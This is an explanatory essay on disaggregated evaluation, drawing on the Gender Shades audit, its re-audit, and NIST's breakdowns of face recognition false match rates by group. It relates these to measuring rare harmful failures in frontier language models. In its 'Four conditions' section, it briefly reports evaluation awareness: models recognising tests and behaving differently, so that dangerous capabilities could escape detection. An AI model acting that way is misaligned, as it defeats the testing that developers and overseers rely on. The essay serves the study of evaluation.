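# Disaggregated evaluation and the detection of rare AI failures

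## Why an average can hide a serious failure

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring an AI system's performance separately for each group of people, inputs or conditions, whereas the more common practice is to report one overall figure. Its best-known results concern software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had been testing face recognition for decades when it published its own breakdown by race, sex, age and country of birth in 2019, as Barocas, Guo and colleagues recount in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021). Rare dangerous behaviour in large AI models seems at first to be a similar problem, because a model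 can answer well almost every time while its overall scores give little information about the exceptions.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that most AI testing follows. Testers run the system on many examples of a task, score each one (for instance, 1 for a correctly labelled image and 0 for a wrong one), and combine the scores into a single number such as percentage accuracy. That number is an aggregate score, and a standardised set of tasks for producing it is a benchmark. Aggregate scores are popular because they let anyone compare two systems at a glance, but averaging can give very different tasks equal weight. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a language model benchmark, averages over 200 tasks, so a task about sports counts for as much as a task about causal reasoning.

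A subgroup is any part of the test set, or of real use, that shares a stated property, such as a language or a skin type. Barocas and colleagues reserve the term "disaggregated evaluation" for groups of people, while Burnell and colleagues recommend breakdowns by any feature of the problem that might affect performance. The wider sense is more useful here and fits the method's history, since face recognition researchers were already reporting results by pose and lighting in the early 2000s. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

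### The arithmetic

Suppose that every input in a test set belongs to exactly one group. Then

overall error = sum over groups of (share of the group × error in the group)

The overall error is the sum of each group's contribution, which is the group's share of all test inputs multiplied by the fraction of the group's inputs on which the system fails. The shares add up to 1. Barocas and colleagues give an example with 100 test items, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every item from A right and every item from B wrong. The overall error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the system is 90% accurate overall but fails completely for group B.

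The identity also limits how much an average can conceal. No product in the sum is negative, so no single product can exceed the total. A group's error can therefore be at most the overall error divided by the group's share of the test set, so the limit is looser for smaller groups. If the overall error is 0.5%, a group that makes up half of the test set cannot have an error above 1%, but a group that makes up 1% could have an error of 50%. The system could fail on every member of a group that makes up 0.1% and still have an overall error of 0.5%.

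Each group's share of the average also reflects the makeup of the test set, not the world. Burnell and colleagues point out that a gender classifier's accuracy would rise sharply if testers used only light-skinned faces, even though the classifier had not changed. For this reason, researchers who train systems to handle small groups well often also report worst-group error, the error rate on the subgroup where the system does worst, or the corresponding accuracy. Average and worst-group performance can change independently. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes networks that are highly accurate on average but consistently fail on atypical groups, because they have learned correlations that hold for most of the data but not for those groups. A different training method raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, but average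 accuracy was high throughout, so someone tracking only the average would have missed the original fault and most of the improvement.

### Concentrated and diffuse failure

Two hypothetical systems have the same average failure rate of 0.5%. System A fails half the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. System B fails with a probability of 0.5% on every input. Breaking down the results can reveal the group of inputs on which System A fails, but no such group exists for System B.

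| | Share of inputs | Error of system A | Error of system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special group | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| All other inputs | 99% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Whole test set | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

On a million inputs, each system fails about 5,000 times, so their aggregate scores are about the same. Breaking the results down by the right property makes the difference immediately clear. On 100 inputs from the special group, system A would fail about 50 times, while system B would have about a 61% chance of not failing at all.

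System A has a concentrated failure, which happens often under some condition and rarely or never elsewhere. System B has a diffuse failure, which happens with a similar low probability on all inputs. System A's developer can retrain it on the inputs that meet the condition or block them, but no way of dividing the test data would give system B's developer a similar group to work on.

A breakdown can also hide system A's failure. If testers split its inputs by a property unrelated to the failure, such as the day of the week, then every slice contains about 1% of special inputs and shows an error of about 0.5%, so system A looks exactly like system B. A flat breakdown is therefore weak evidence that a failure is diffuse, since the testers may have chosen the wrong groups.

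A model's failures can be concentrated in one group of inputs and still be spread thinly within that group. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested several language models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it generated one answer to each by always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, they found at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of the requests. Most users never make a harmful request, but within this special group, much of the failure was spread thinly over many requests. Whether a failure counts as concentrated or diffuse therefore depends on how finely the inputs are divided.

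### Errors of unequal harm

The calculation so far counts every failure equally, but some failures harm users more than others. A harm-weighted version of the identity would multiply each group's contribution by the average harm of an error in that group. Suppose a system makes a trivial mistake, causing one unit of harm, on 5% of inputs, and a disastrous mistake, causing 10,000 units, on one input in 10,000. Its error rate is 5.01%. The trivial mistakes cause an average of 0.05 units of harm per input and the disastrous ones cause 1 unit, so the disastrous mistakes account for about 95% of the expected harm but only 0.01 percentage points of the error rate. Eliminating them entirely would lower the error rate only to 5%.

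In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They used AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had one. The model was therefore worse at detecting the untreated cases, which were still life-threatening.

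Language models with the same error rate can also differ in how bad their errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and graded the answers from 0, for correct, to 4, for confident invention. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 0.586. Wang then fitted a slope used in earthquake research to each model's more severe errors. On the fitted curves, each extra point of severity cuts the number of errors at or above that level by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 for Ministral-14B, so errors decline much more slowly with severity in DeepSeek-V3.2. This ranking deserves some caution, because the slope correlated only weakly (0.13) across the 21 models with a simpler measure, the proportion of errors that are severe. It is much more certain that an error rate leaves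 out severity, because it counts a wrong date and an invented court ruling equally.

Accounting for the severity of errors takes expert labour. For *First, do NOHARM*, a test of medical advice from AI systems, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate 4,249 possible clinical actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained potentially severe errors, even though such models score very well on tests of medical knowledge. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

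A tail failure, named for the thin end of a probability distribution, is a rare failure that is much more harmful than the usual errors. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the idea exact by scoring each response for severity, setting a threshold, and asking how likely a prompt drawn from a stated distribution is to produce a response at or above it. This probability depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts, just as an average error depends on the relative sizes of the groups. The researchers measured runaway length and endless repetition, which are more expensive than dangerous, but the definition fits any behaviour that someone can score. Whether tail failures are concentrated or diffuse depends on where they occur, not on how rare or severe they are.

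The concern is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. These models do many kinds of work for very large numbers of people, so failures that are unlikely in any one use can still happen often. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will produce on average one harmful output every day.

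### Two aims of a breakdown

People break scores down for two purposes. One is to assess fairness between groups of people, where the main concern is the gap in performance. Barocas and colleagues explain that evaluators often choose groups that are already disadvantaged, because worse performance may compound existing injustice. They cite a study of five commercial speech recognition systems, all of which made many more word errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. This unfairness matters even though a misheard word seldom puts anyone in danger.

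The other purpose is to detect dangerous behaviour. This means measuring how often a harmful failure happens in the worst-affected group, which need not be a group of people, as the chest drains show. A system that fails equally often for everyone passes a fairness comparison but may still be too dangerous to use. A developer could also close a gap between groups by making the system worse for the group it served best, which would not reduce the danger. Some findings serve both purposes. Barocas and colleagues describe a system used to enrol high-risk patients in a care programme. The system gave different risk scores to Black and white patients with comparable health, an inequality that could also leave sick people without care. Still, a method's success in exposing unfairness is not automatically evidence that it will expose danger.

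### Four conditions

The case for carrying the method over from face analysis to dangerous behaviour in frontier models depends on four conditions:

1. The average hides the failure.
2. The failures gather in groups that people can name in advance or find afterwards.
3. Testers can test each group often enough to measure its failure rate.
4. The system behaves in the test as it does in use.

The first is partly a matter of arithmetic, but it does not always hold. In system B, every input carries the same risk of failure, so the average accurately reflects how often failures occur. It hides only how harmful they are, and sorting inputs into groups does not reveal that.

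The second condition is difficult to meet because it requires knowing where to look. Skin type and sex were obvious candidates for a face classifier. But a general-purpose model accepts almost any text, and a topic, a task length or some combination of properties that has no name might trigger a failure. Outsiders need the result for each test item to search for such patterns, but Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

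The third condition is that each group has enough test inputs. The standard procedure sorts the test data into groups and computes the error in each one separately. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), even a moderately large test set soon has too little data per group when the groups combine several properties. Rare failures require even more data, since a group needs enough inputs for the failure to appear at all.

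The fourth condition can arise with any system. A shop's wall-mounted camera does not take well-lit portraits, so testing face detection on portraits may be a poor guide to how well it will work in the shop. Frontier models add a further difficulty called evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use since the previous edition in January 2025, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

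If all four conditions held, developers could use group results to put an upper limit on the overall error rate, because an average over groups can never exceed the error rate of the worst group, whatever the shares. Suppose the groups cover every kind of use and the error rate in each group stays the same outside the test. A developer who had measured a low enough rate of dangerous behaviour in every group could then promise a low overall rate, even if the mix of users and tasks changed completely after release. The developer could also use a high rate in one group to decide which uses to block or which behaviour to retrain. Frontier models would pose the same kind of problem as face analysis, on a much larger scale, and better labels and more test data would solve much of it.

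## The Gender Shades audit of error by skin type and gender

The Gender Shades audit tested three gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Each classifier labeled a photograph of a face "male" or "female". Developers could submit photographs over the internet and use the labels in their own products. According to Buolamwini and Gebru, none of the classifiers' documentation included accuracy figures on existing benchmarks.

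Researchers had broken down results for such programs before, but in ways that could not have revealed this problem. A 2015 NIST report found that classifiers were less accurate on women than on men. It used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. An earlier study divided people only into Caucasian and non-Caucasian and concluded that ethnicity had no effect. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore needed different groups and different photographs.

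### Building the test set

Gender Shades first examined the makeup of two existing face datasets. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, contained 500 public figures and was meant to be geographically diverse. Adience, from 2014, had 2,194 people with photographs clear enough to label. One of the researchers assigned a skin type to one photograph of each person. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or about 22 people.

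The skin type labels came from the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer and which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred it to racial categories because those differ between countries and change over time, and because people in a single category can have very different skin. The scale is skewed toward lighter skin, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as white. The researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", partly because a label judged from a photograph can easily be off by one type.

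"Gender Shades" introduced the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a dataset of portraits of 1,270 members of the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, their countries' populations were near opposite ends of the range of skin types, and official portraits were easy to obtain under permissive licences. A dermatologist gave the definitive skin-type labels. The gender labels were based on names, titles and appearance. They were binary because the audited products returned only two answers, so the audit could not measure how the products treated transgender people.

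Combining the two labels gives four intersectional subgroups, which are subgroups defined by two or more properties. The smallest, darker-skinned women, had about 270 members. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran all the portraits through the three products. They included Face++ because earlier work had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to do better on their own populations. The portraits were an easy test, with steady lighting, little variation in pose and neutral or smiling faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

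### The results

| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft error | IBM error | Face++ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

Microsoft's overall error follows from its four group errors and the groups' shares:

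0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% = 4.43% + 1.50% + 0.40% + 0% ≈ 6.3%

The same sum reproduces IBM's 12.1%, but for Face++ it gives 9.2% instead of the reported 10.0%. The 6.0% error printed for Face++ on lighter-skinned women is probably a mistake, because the paper's separate figures for all women and for all lighter-skinned people both imply about 9.5%, and using that value brings the sum to 10.0%. This does not affect the main finding.

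Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the subjects but accounted for between 61.0% and 72.4% of each product's errors. Lighter-skinned men were 30.3% of the subjects and accounted for at most 2.4% of any product's errors.

Splitting the results by gender or skin type alone would have revealed only part of this. Microsoft's error was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. For Face++, splitting by skin type alone would have been misleading. It classified darker-skinned men more accurately than any other group, but its error was 16.5% for darker-skinned people overall and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people, which would have suggested a problem for everyone with darker skin.

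The error rate for "darker-skinned women" is itself an average over three skin types. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019), presented to a committee of the US Congress, breaks the results down by all six types. In the worst case, the error rate for women reached 47%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels.

### The same classifier on an older dataset

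What would Microsoft's classifier have scored on a dataset with the make-up of IJB-A? That dataset was 4.4% darker-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. Keeping the four error rates fixed and changing only the shares gives

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% = 0.92% + 0.96% + 0.34% + 0% ≈ 2.2%

This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the error rates carry over from one set of photographs to the other. They probably would not, since the pictures in IJB-A vary more in pose, lighting and expression. But it isolates the effect of the mix of subjects, which alone would cut Microsoft's overall error by almost two-thirds and IBM's from 12.1% to about 5.1%.

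In a test of 500 people, a 2.2% error rate is 11 mistakes, about 5 of them on darker-skinned women. The total alone would give little reason to look further, and anyone who did would have only 22 darker-skinned women to examine, enough to raise a suspicion but too few to measure the error rate well. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark fixed both problems. Its roughly 270 darker-skinned women were more than enough to detect a failure that affected at least a fifth of them, but would have been far too few to detect one that affected one in ten thousand.

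### Were the photographs to blame?

Skin type closely tracks continent in this dataset, where 96.9% of the European parliamentarians were lighter-skinned and 86.2% of the African ones were darker-skinned. The European portraits also tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. The classifiers' higher error rates on darker-skinned faces may therefore be due to differences in the photographs rather than skin type.

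The South African portraits allowed a check on this. They were comparable in resolution to the European ones, had the most consistent pose and lighting of all six countries, and showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members of parliament. On these portraits, Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women, 0.5% of the darker-skinned men and nobody else. IBM's classifier misclassified 33.1% of the darker-skinned women and at most 5.7% of any other group.

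Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that differences between the countries' photographs could not fully explain the gap. That seems right, and the check is a good example of how to test a breakdown for a confounder (a second property that varies along with the one of interest). But only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so an error rate of zero for them is weak evidence. The check also cannot rule out a problem within a single parliament's portraits, because cameras' default settings often expose lighter skin better.

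### The re-audit

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, and the results became public in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the companies' new versions, as reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon's Rekognition and the software of Kairos, a small face recognition firm, neither of which was in the first audit.

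| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

All three of the original companies reduced their error rates, most of all for darker-skinned women, though they remained the worst-served group in every product. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

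Much of each system's overall improvement came from fewer errors on darker-skinned women. They make up 21.3% of the test set, so the 19.3-point drop in Microsoft's error rate for them lowered its overall error rate by about 4.1 points, out of a total improvement of 5.7. The figure is about 6.5 of 8.3 points for Face++ and about 3.8 of 7.7 for IBM. Improving results for the worst group was also the quickest way to improve the average, at least on a test set where that group was large enough to affect the average noticeably. On a test set with the same mix of groups as IJB-A, the same drop for Microsoft would have lowered the average by less than one point.

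Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Their results look much like those of the original three companies a year earlier. This is suggestive evidence at best that public naming led the original three to improve, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. IBM told MIT News in February 2018 that it had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper, though the company had taken up the questions that Buolamwini raised.

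It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond portraits of politicians. The companies did not have the benchmark, but they could build a close copy from the paper, and IBM did. A company that tuned its product to such a copy could score well on the re-audit without doing equally well on other photographs of the same kinds of people.

These scores describe products from 2017 and 2018 and should not be read as a guide to current systems. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, reports that IBM no longer makes face recognition or analysis software and that Microsoft decided to retire gender classification. The League has stopped providing the original photographs, many of which European data protection law now covers, so outsiders cannot easily rerun the test on them.

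### Amazon's objections

Amazon responded to the re-audit in January 2019 with *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, in which Matt Wood, a manager at its cloud division, AWS, called the paper misleading. Wood said the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and that Amazon had significantly improved the software in November 2018. AWS had tested the newer version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and had found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification.

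Both results could be true. The re-audit took place in August, and Amazon may have fixed the problem by November. Amazon's test was also larger, with 1,000 women per group. But AWS published no error rates or images, and it grouped people by ethnicity, which is a poor substitute for skin type, as Buolamwini and Gebru had explained. The software could do well on an "African American" group made up mostly of lighter-skinned people and still fail on darker-skinned women. In her reply, summarised in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini also criticised the missing details and added that some customers stay on older versions.

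Wood also objected that the re-audit did not state a confidence threshold. Many classifiers return a confidence score with each answer, and users can discard answers that score below a threshold, which can greatly change the results. IBM tested its new classifier on its own copy of the benchmark and reported an error of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%, whereas the auditors had counted every answer and taken whichever label scored higher.

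Wood was right that an error rate means little without the threshold, but a high threshold does not solve the problem. In the original audit, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women, so a strict cut-off would discard more answers for them than for any other group. The error rate would then exclude the wrong answers that were discarded. A fair report would give both the error rate and the share of answers discarded for each group. The re-audit had a smaller problem of the same kind, because it left out faces that the software failed to detect.

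A threshold also protects people only if customers apply it. Amazon recommended a 99% threshold for police use of face recognition. Biometric Update reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, a Rekognition customer, told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later said that it used the software only to generate leads and that officers made the final decisions. An audit that aims to describe real use may well be right to test the default setting.

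Several prominent researchers took the auditors' side. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* describes a letter accusing Amazon of misrepresenting the technical details of the work. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS.

### Classifying a face and recognising one

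Wood's remaining objection was that the paper tested gender classification, whereas police use face recognition, a separate feature that tries to establish whether two photographs show the same person. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) similarly noted that many people had cited two studies of gender classification, one of them Gender Shades, as evidence against face recognition, which neither study had evaluated.

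A gender classifier assigns one of two built-in classes to a single photograph. A recognition program has no built-in list of people. It converts each photograph into a list of numbers that relate to identity, compares two such lists to produce a similarity score, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can go wrong by matching two strangers or by failing to match two pictures of one person, and both errors are different from mistaking a woman for a man. An error rate of 34.7% in gender classification is therefore not an estimate of how often a recognition system will match the wrong person.

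This is a sound objection to careless citation, but it doesn't undermine the audit's own finding, and Buolamwini and Gebru had already called for separate tests of face detection, identification and verification. Their work helped motivate NIST's study, which found large differences between groups in face recognition, though in different kinds of error. The classifier results were a useful hint about which groups to test next, but the error rates had to be measured again for the new task. Likewise, a breakdown of a language model's errors in one use may not hold for another.

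### Skin type as a label and as a cause

Buolamwini and Gebru warned that the errors might be caused by face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that go along with darker skin and were rare in the companies' training data, rather than by darker skin itself. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these possibilities in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. Most of the team worked at IBM Research and so had an interest in the outcome, but they still reported that IBM's August 2018 classifier misclassified the gender of 17.5% of darker-skinned women in their own copy of the parliamentary dataset, close to the re-audit's figure.

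Their first experiment changed only the brightness of the skin in each photograph. They used two methods, a simple shift in brightness and a slower one that produced more realistic images. If skin tone caused the errors, lightening the faces of darker-skinned women should have corrected many of them. For most of the 212 women the classifier's score hardly changed, and only 5 women (with the first method) or 9 (with the second) went from misclassified to correctly classified. Darkening the faces of 296 lighter-skinned women produced at most 2 new errors.

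Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect, which is a little strong. An error rate of 17.5% among 212 women is about 37 mistakes, and lightening the skin tone corrected roughly 14% to 24% of them. Skin tone therefore seems to explain a minority of the errors.

The team next examined whether hair length explained the gap. The classifier correctly classified 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 99.5% and 90%. In the dataset, 72% of darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of lighter-skinned women. To test the effect of hair, the team trained new classifiers and tested them on photographs cropped to exclude it. The gap persisted, with one of these classifiers correctly classifying 80.6% of lighter-skinned women and 66.3% of darker-skinned women. A gap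 can therefore arise even when hair is not visible, but the experiment does not show that hair was irrelevant to IBM's commercial product, which the team could not retrain or restrict to cropped faces.

Finally, the researchers looked for the smallest part of each image that was enough for a classifier to give the same answer. For women this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with makeup. The researchers had trained this simple classifier on photographs of celebrities, so the result is only a clue about the commercial products. It fits the idea that the products had learned from a narrow range of women. IBM's later improvement does not identify the cause of the errors either, since the company changed both its training images and its neural network. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) still listed the poor understanding of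 the causes as a limitation of this research.

Breaking down errors by skin type and gender still located the failure well enough for the companies to reduce it, even though skin tone explained only a small part of it. But a label that works because it is correlated with the real cause may stop working when the population changes. In a parliament where most darker-skinned women had long hair, the same audit of the same classifier might have found a much smaller gap, even though the classifier could still have had a high error rate on short-haired women.

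## False match rates by group in NIST and British police tests

Face recognition systems make errors much less often than the gender classifiers in Gender Shades. NIST tests them at a setting where about 3 in every 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match, and it can still measure that error rate for dozens of groups. NIST's work is therefore a better precedent than Gender Shades for finding rare failures.

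### From two photographs to a decision

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold its operator set in advance. Developers choose their own scales for this score, so 0.8 from one product means something different from 0.8 from another, and neither is the probability of a match.

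A match between two different people is a false match, and a failure to match two photographs of one person is a false non-match. The rates are

false match rate = comparisons of different people that reach the threshold ÷ all comparisons of different people

false non-match rate = comparisons of the same person that fall short of it ÷ all comparisons of the same person

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. After a false non-match, a phone's owner can usually unlock it on a second attempt, but a false match lets a stranger in.

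### One threshold for everyone

Suppose an algorithm gives pairs of photographs slightly higher scores in group B than in group A, whether or not both photographs show the same person. In this invented example, photographs of two different people score 0 on average in group A and 1 in group B, while two photographs of the same person average 7 in group A and 8 in group B. In each case, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

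| | False match rate, A | False match rate, B | False non-match rate, A | False non-match rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 4 for both groups | 0.003% | 0.135% | 0.135% | 0.003% |
| Threshold of 4 for A and 5 for B | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.135% | 0.135% |

At the same threshold, two strangers in group B match 43 times as often as two strangers in group A. The groups' scores differ only slightly, but a threshold strict enough to make false matches rare lies far out in the tail of the score distribution, where a small shift changes the false match rate by a large factor.

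The second row shows how a common way of reporting results can hide the problem. Researchers often choose a target false match rate, find the threshold that achieves it in each group, and then compare the false non-match rates. In this example, they would find the same false non-match rate in both groups. But a real system usually applies one threshold to everyone because it can't adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph. Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for this practice and recommend reporting both error rates for every group at the same threshold.

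### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers for their 2019 report, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the rest, the team used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

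False positive (wrong match) rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative (missed match) rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people born in Eastern Europe. They were also two to five times as common for women as for men, and more common for children and old people than for the middle-aged.

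Some algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern, with low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. Grother and colleagues suggest that a developer's location roughly indicates whose faces it trained on, though they did not test any explanation. If they are right, East Asian faces are not inherently harder to tell apart, and the group with the highest false match rate depends on how the developer built the algorithm. The team therefore did not average results across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

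Which group had the highest false negative rate depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, which police take with equipment and lighting designed to suit all skin tones, Black people had the lowest rate. In border photographs, which were of lower quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. A breakdown based only on mugshots would have misled a border agency about which groups its system was likely to fail to match.

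### How NIST measures such rare errors

NIST knows who is in each photograph, so a computer can mark every answer right or wrong. Tests of language models rarely have this advantage, because a person or another model usually has to grade the output and may make mistakes.

NIST also gets many comparisons from each photograph. In its main test of false matches, it compared each of 442,019 images with each of 441,517 images of other people, which gives about 195 billion comparisons. Ten times as many images give about a hundred times as many pairs. The roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the Gender Shades dataset would form about 36,000 pairs, and a false match rate of 0.00003 would produce about one false match among them. At the same rate, 10,000 women would form about 50 million pairs and produce about 1,500 false matches.

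Each photograph appears in more than 400,000 of these pairs, so the pairs are not independent. One person whose face the algorithm confuses with many others can cause thousands of false matches. The 195 billion comparisons involve fewer than 700,000 people, so they provide much less information than 195 billion pairs in which nobody appeared twice. This matters most for small groups, where a few unusual faces could determine the result.

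False match rates also depend on how testers pair people. Testers traditionally paired people at random, which produces many easy comparisons, such as an old man with a young woman. When Grother and colleagues paired only people of the same sex, age group and country, false match rates rose more than tenfold within each country. The rate for random pairs averages these harder comparisons with many easy ones, so it understates the risk from an impostor using a stolen passport, who would probably choose one from somebody similar.

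### One algorithm's best and worst groups

NIST still publishes results by group in *FRTE Demographics*, which has a table last updated in March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.00003, then gives the best and worst rates among groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes.

The 2019 report contains an example that shows how to compare such rates. Grother and colleagues tested an algorithm from Imperial College London with a threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.00003 on random pairs of mugshots. They then used it to compare men aged about 35 to 50 with other men of the same age band and country of birth. These are 6 of the 24 countries, with the rates converted from the logarithms in NIST's chart:

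| Country of birth | False match rate | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (lowest) | 0.000021 | 47,000 |
| Poland | 0.000034 | 30,000 |
| Nigeria | 0.00047 | 2,100 |
| China | 0.0010 | 980 |
| Vietnam | 0.0015 | 680 |
| Somalia (highest) | 0.0068 | 150 |

The worst-to-best ratio is 0.0068 ÷ 0.000021, or about 320. NIST also divides the worst rate by the mean of all the groups' rates. The ordinary mean for the 24 countries is 0.00079, which gives a ratio of about 9. But Somalia's rate makes up more than a third of the sum behind that mean, and a very high rate lowers its own ratio by raising the mean. NIST therefore also uses the geometric mean (here, the 24th root of the product of the 24 rates), which a single high value affects less. The geometric mean is 0.00036, which gives a ratio of about 19.

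None of these ratios measures how accurate an algorithm is, so a buyer still needs to see the false match rates themselves. Suppose one algorithm has false match rates of 0.000001 and 0.00005 for two groups, and another has rates of 0.001 and 0.002. The first has a worst-to-best ratio of 50 and the second a ratio of 2, yet the first has much lower rates for both groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes NIST's efforts to deal with this problem and reports that the ratio to the geometric mean was NIST's leading candidate for a summary measure.

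Somalia may also be a misleading example. Parker (2020), in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, written for the Security Industry Association, a trade body, points out that nearly every algorithm had a far higher false match rate for Somalia than for its neighbours. One had a rate of about 1% for Somalia but 0.07% for Ethiopia, whose largest ethnic group Parker calls closely related to Somalia's. Parker suspects differences in photography or mistakes in the labels. For example, if one man had two records labelled with different identities, an algorithm that correctly matched them would appear to have made a false match.

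Leaving Somalia out makes Vietnam the worst group and cuts the worst-to-best ratio from about 320 to about 70. The ratio of the worst group's rate to the geometric mean falls from about 19 to less than 5. Accepting Parker's objection therefore makes the gap much smaller but does not remove it.

### From a pair to a database

Police often search a whole database for one face. Most search algorithms compare the new photograph with each enrolled one in turn, which gives even a very low false match rate many chances to cause an error. For N enrolled photographs, NIST gives the formula

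search false positive rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

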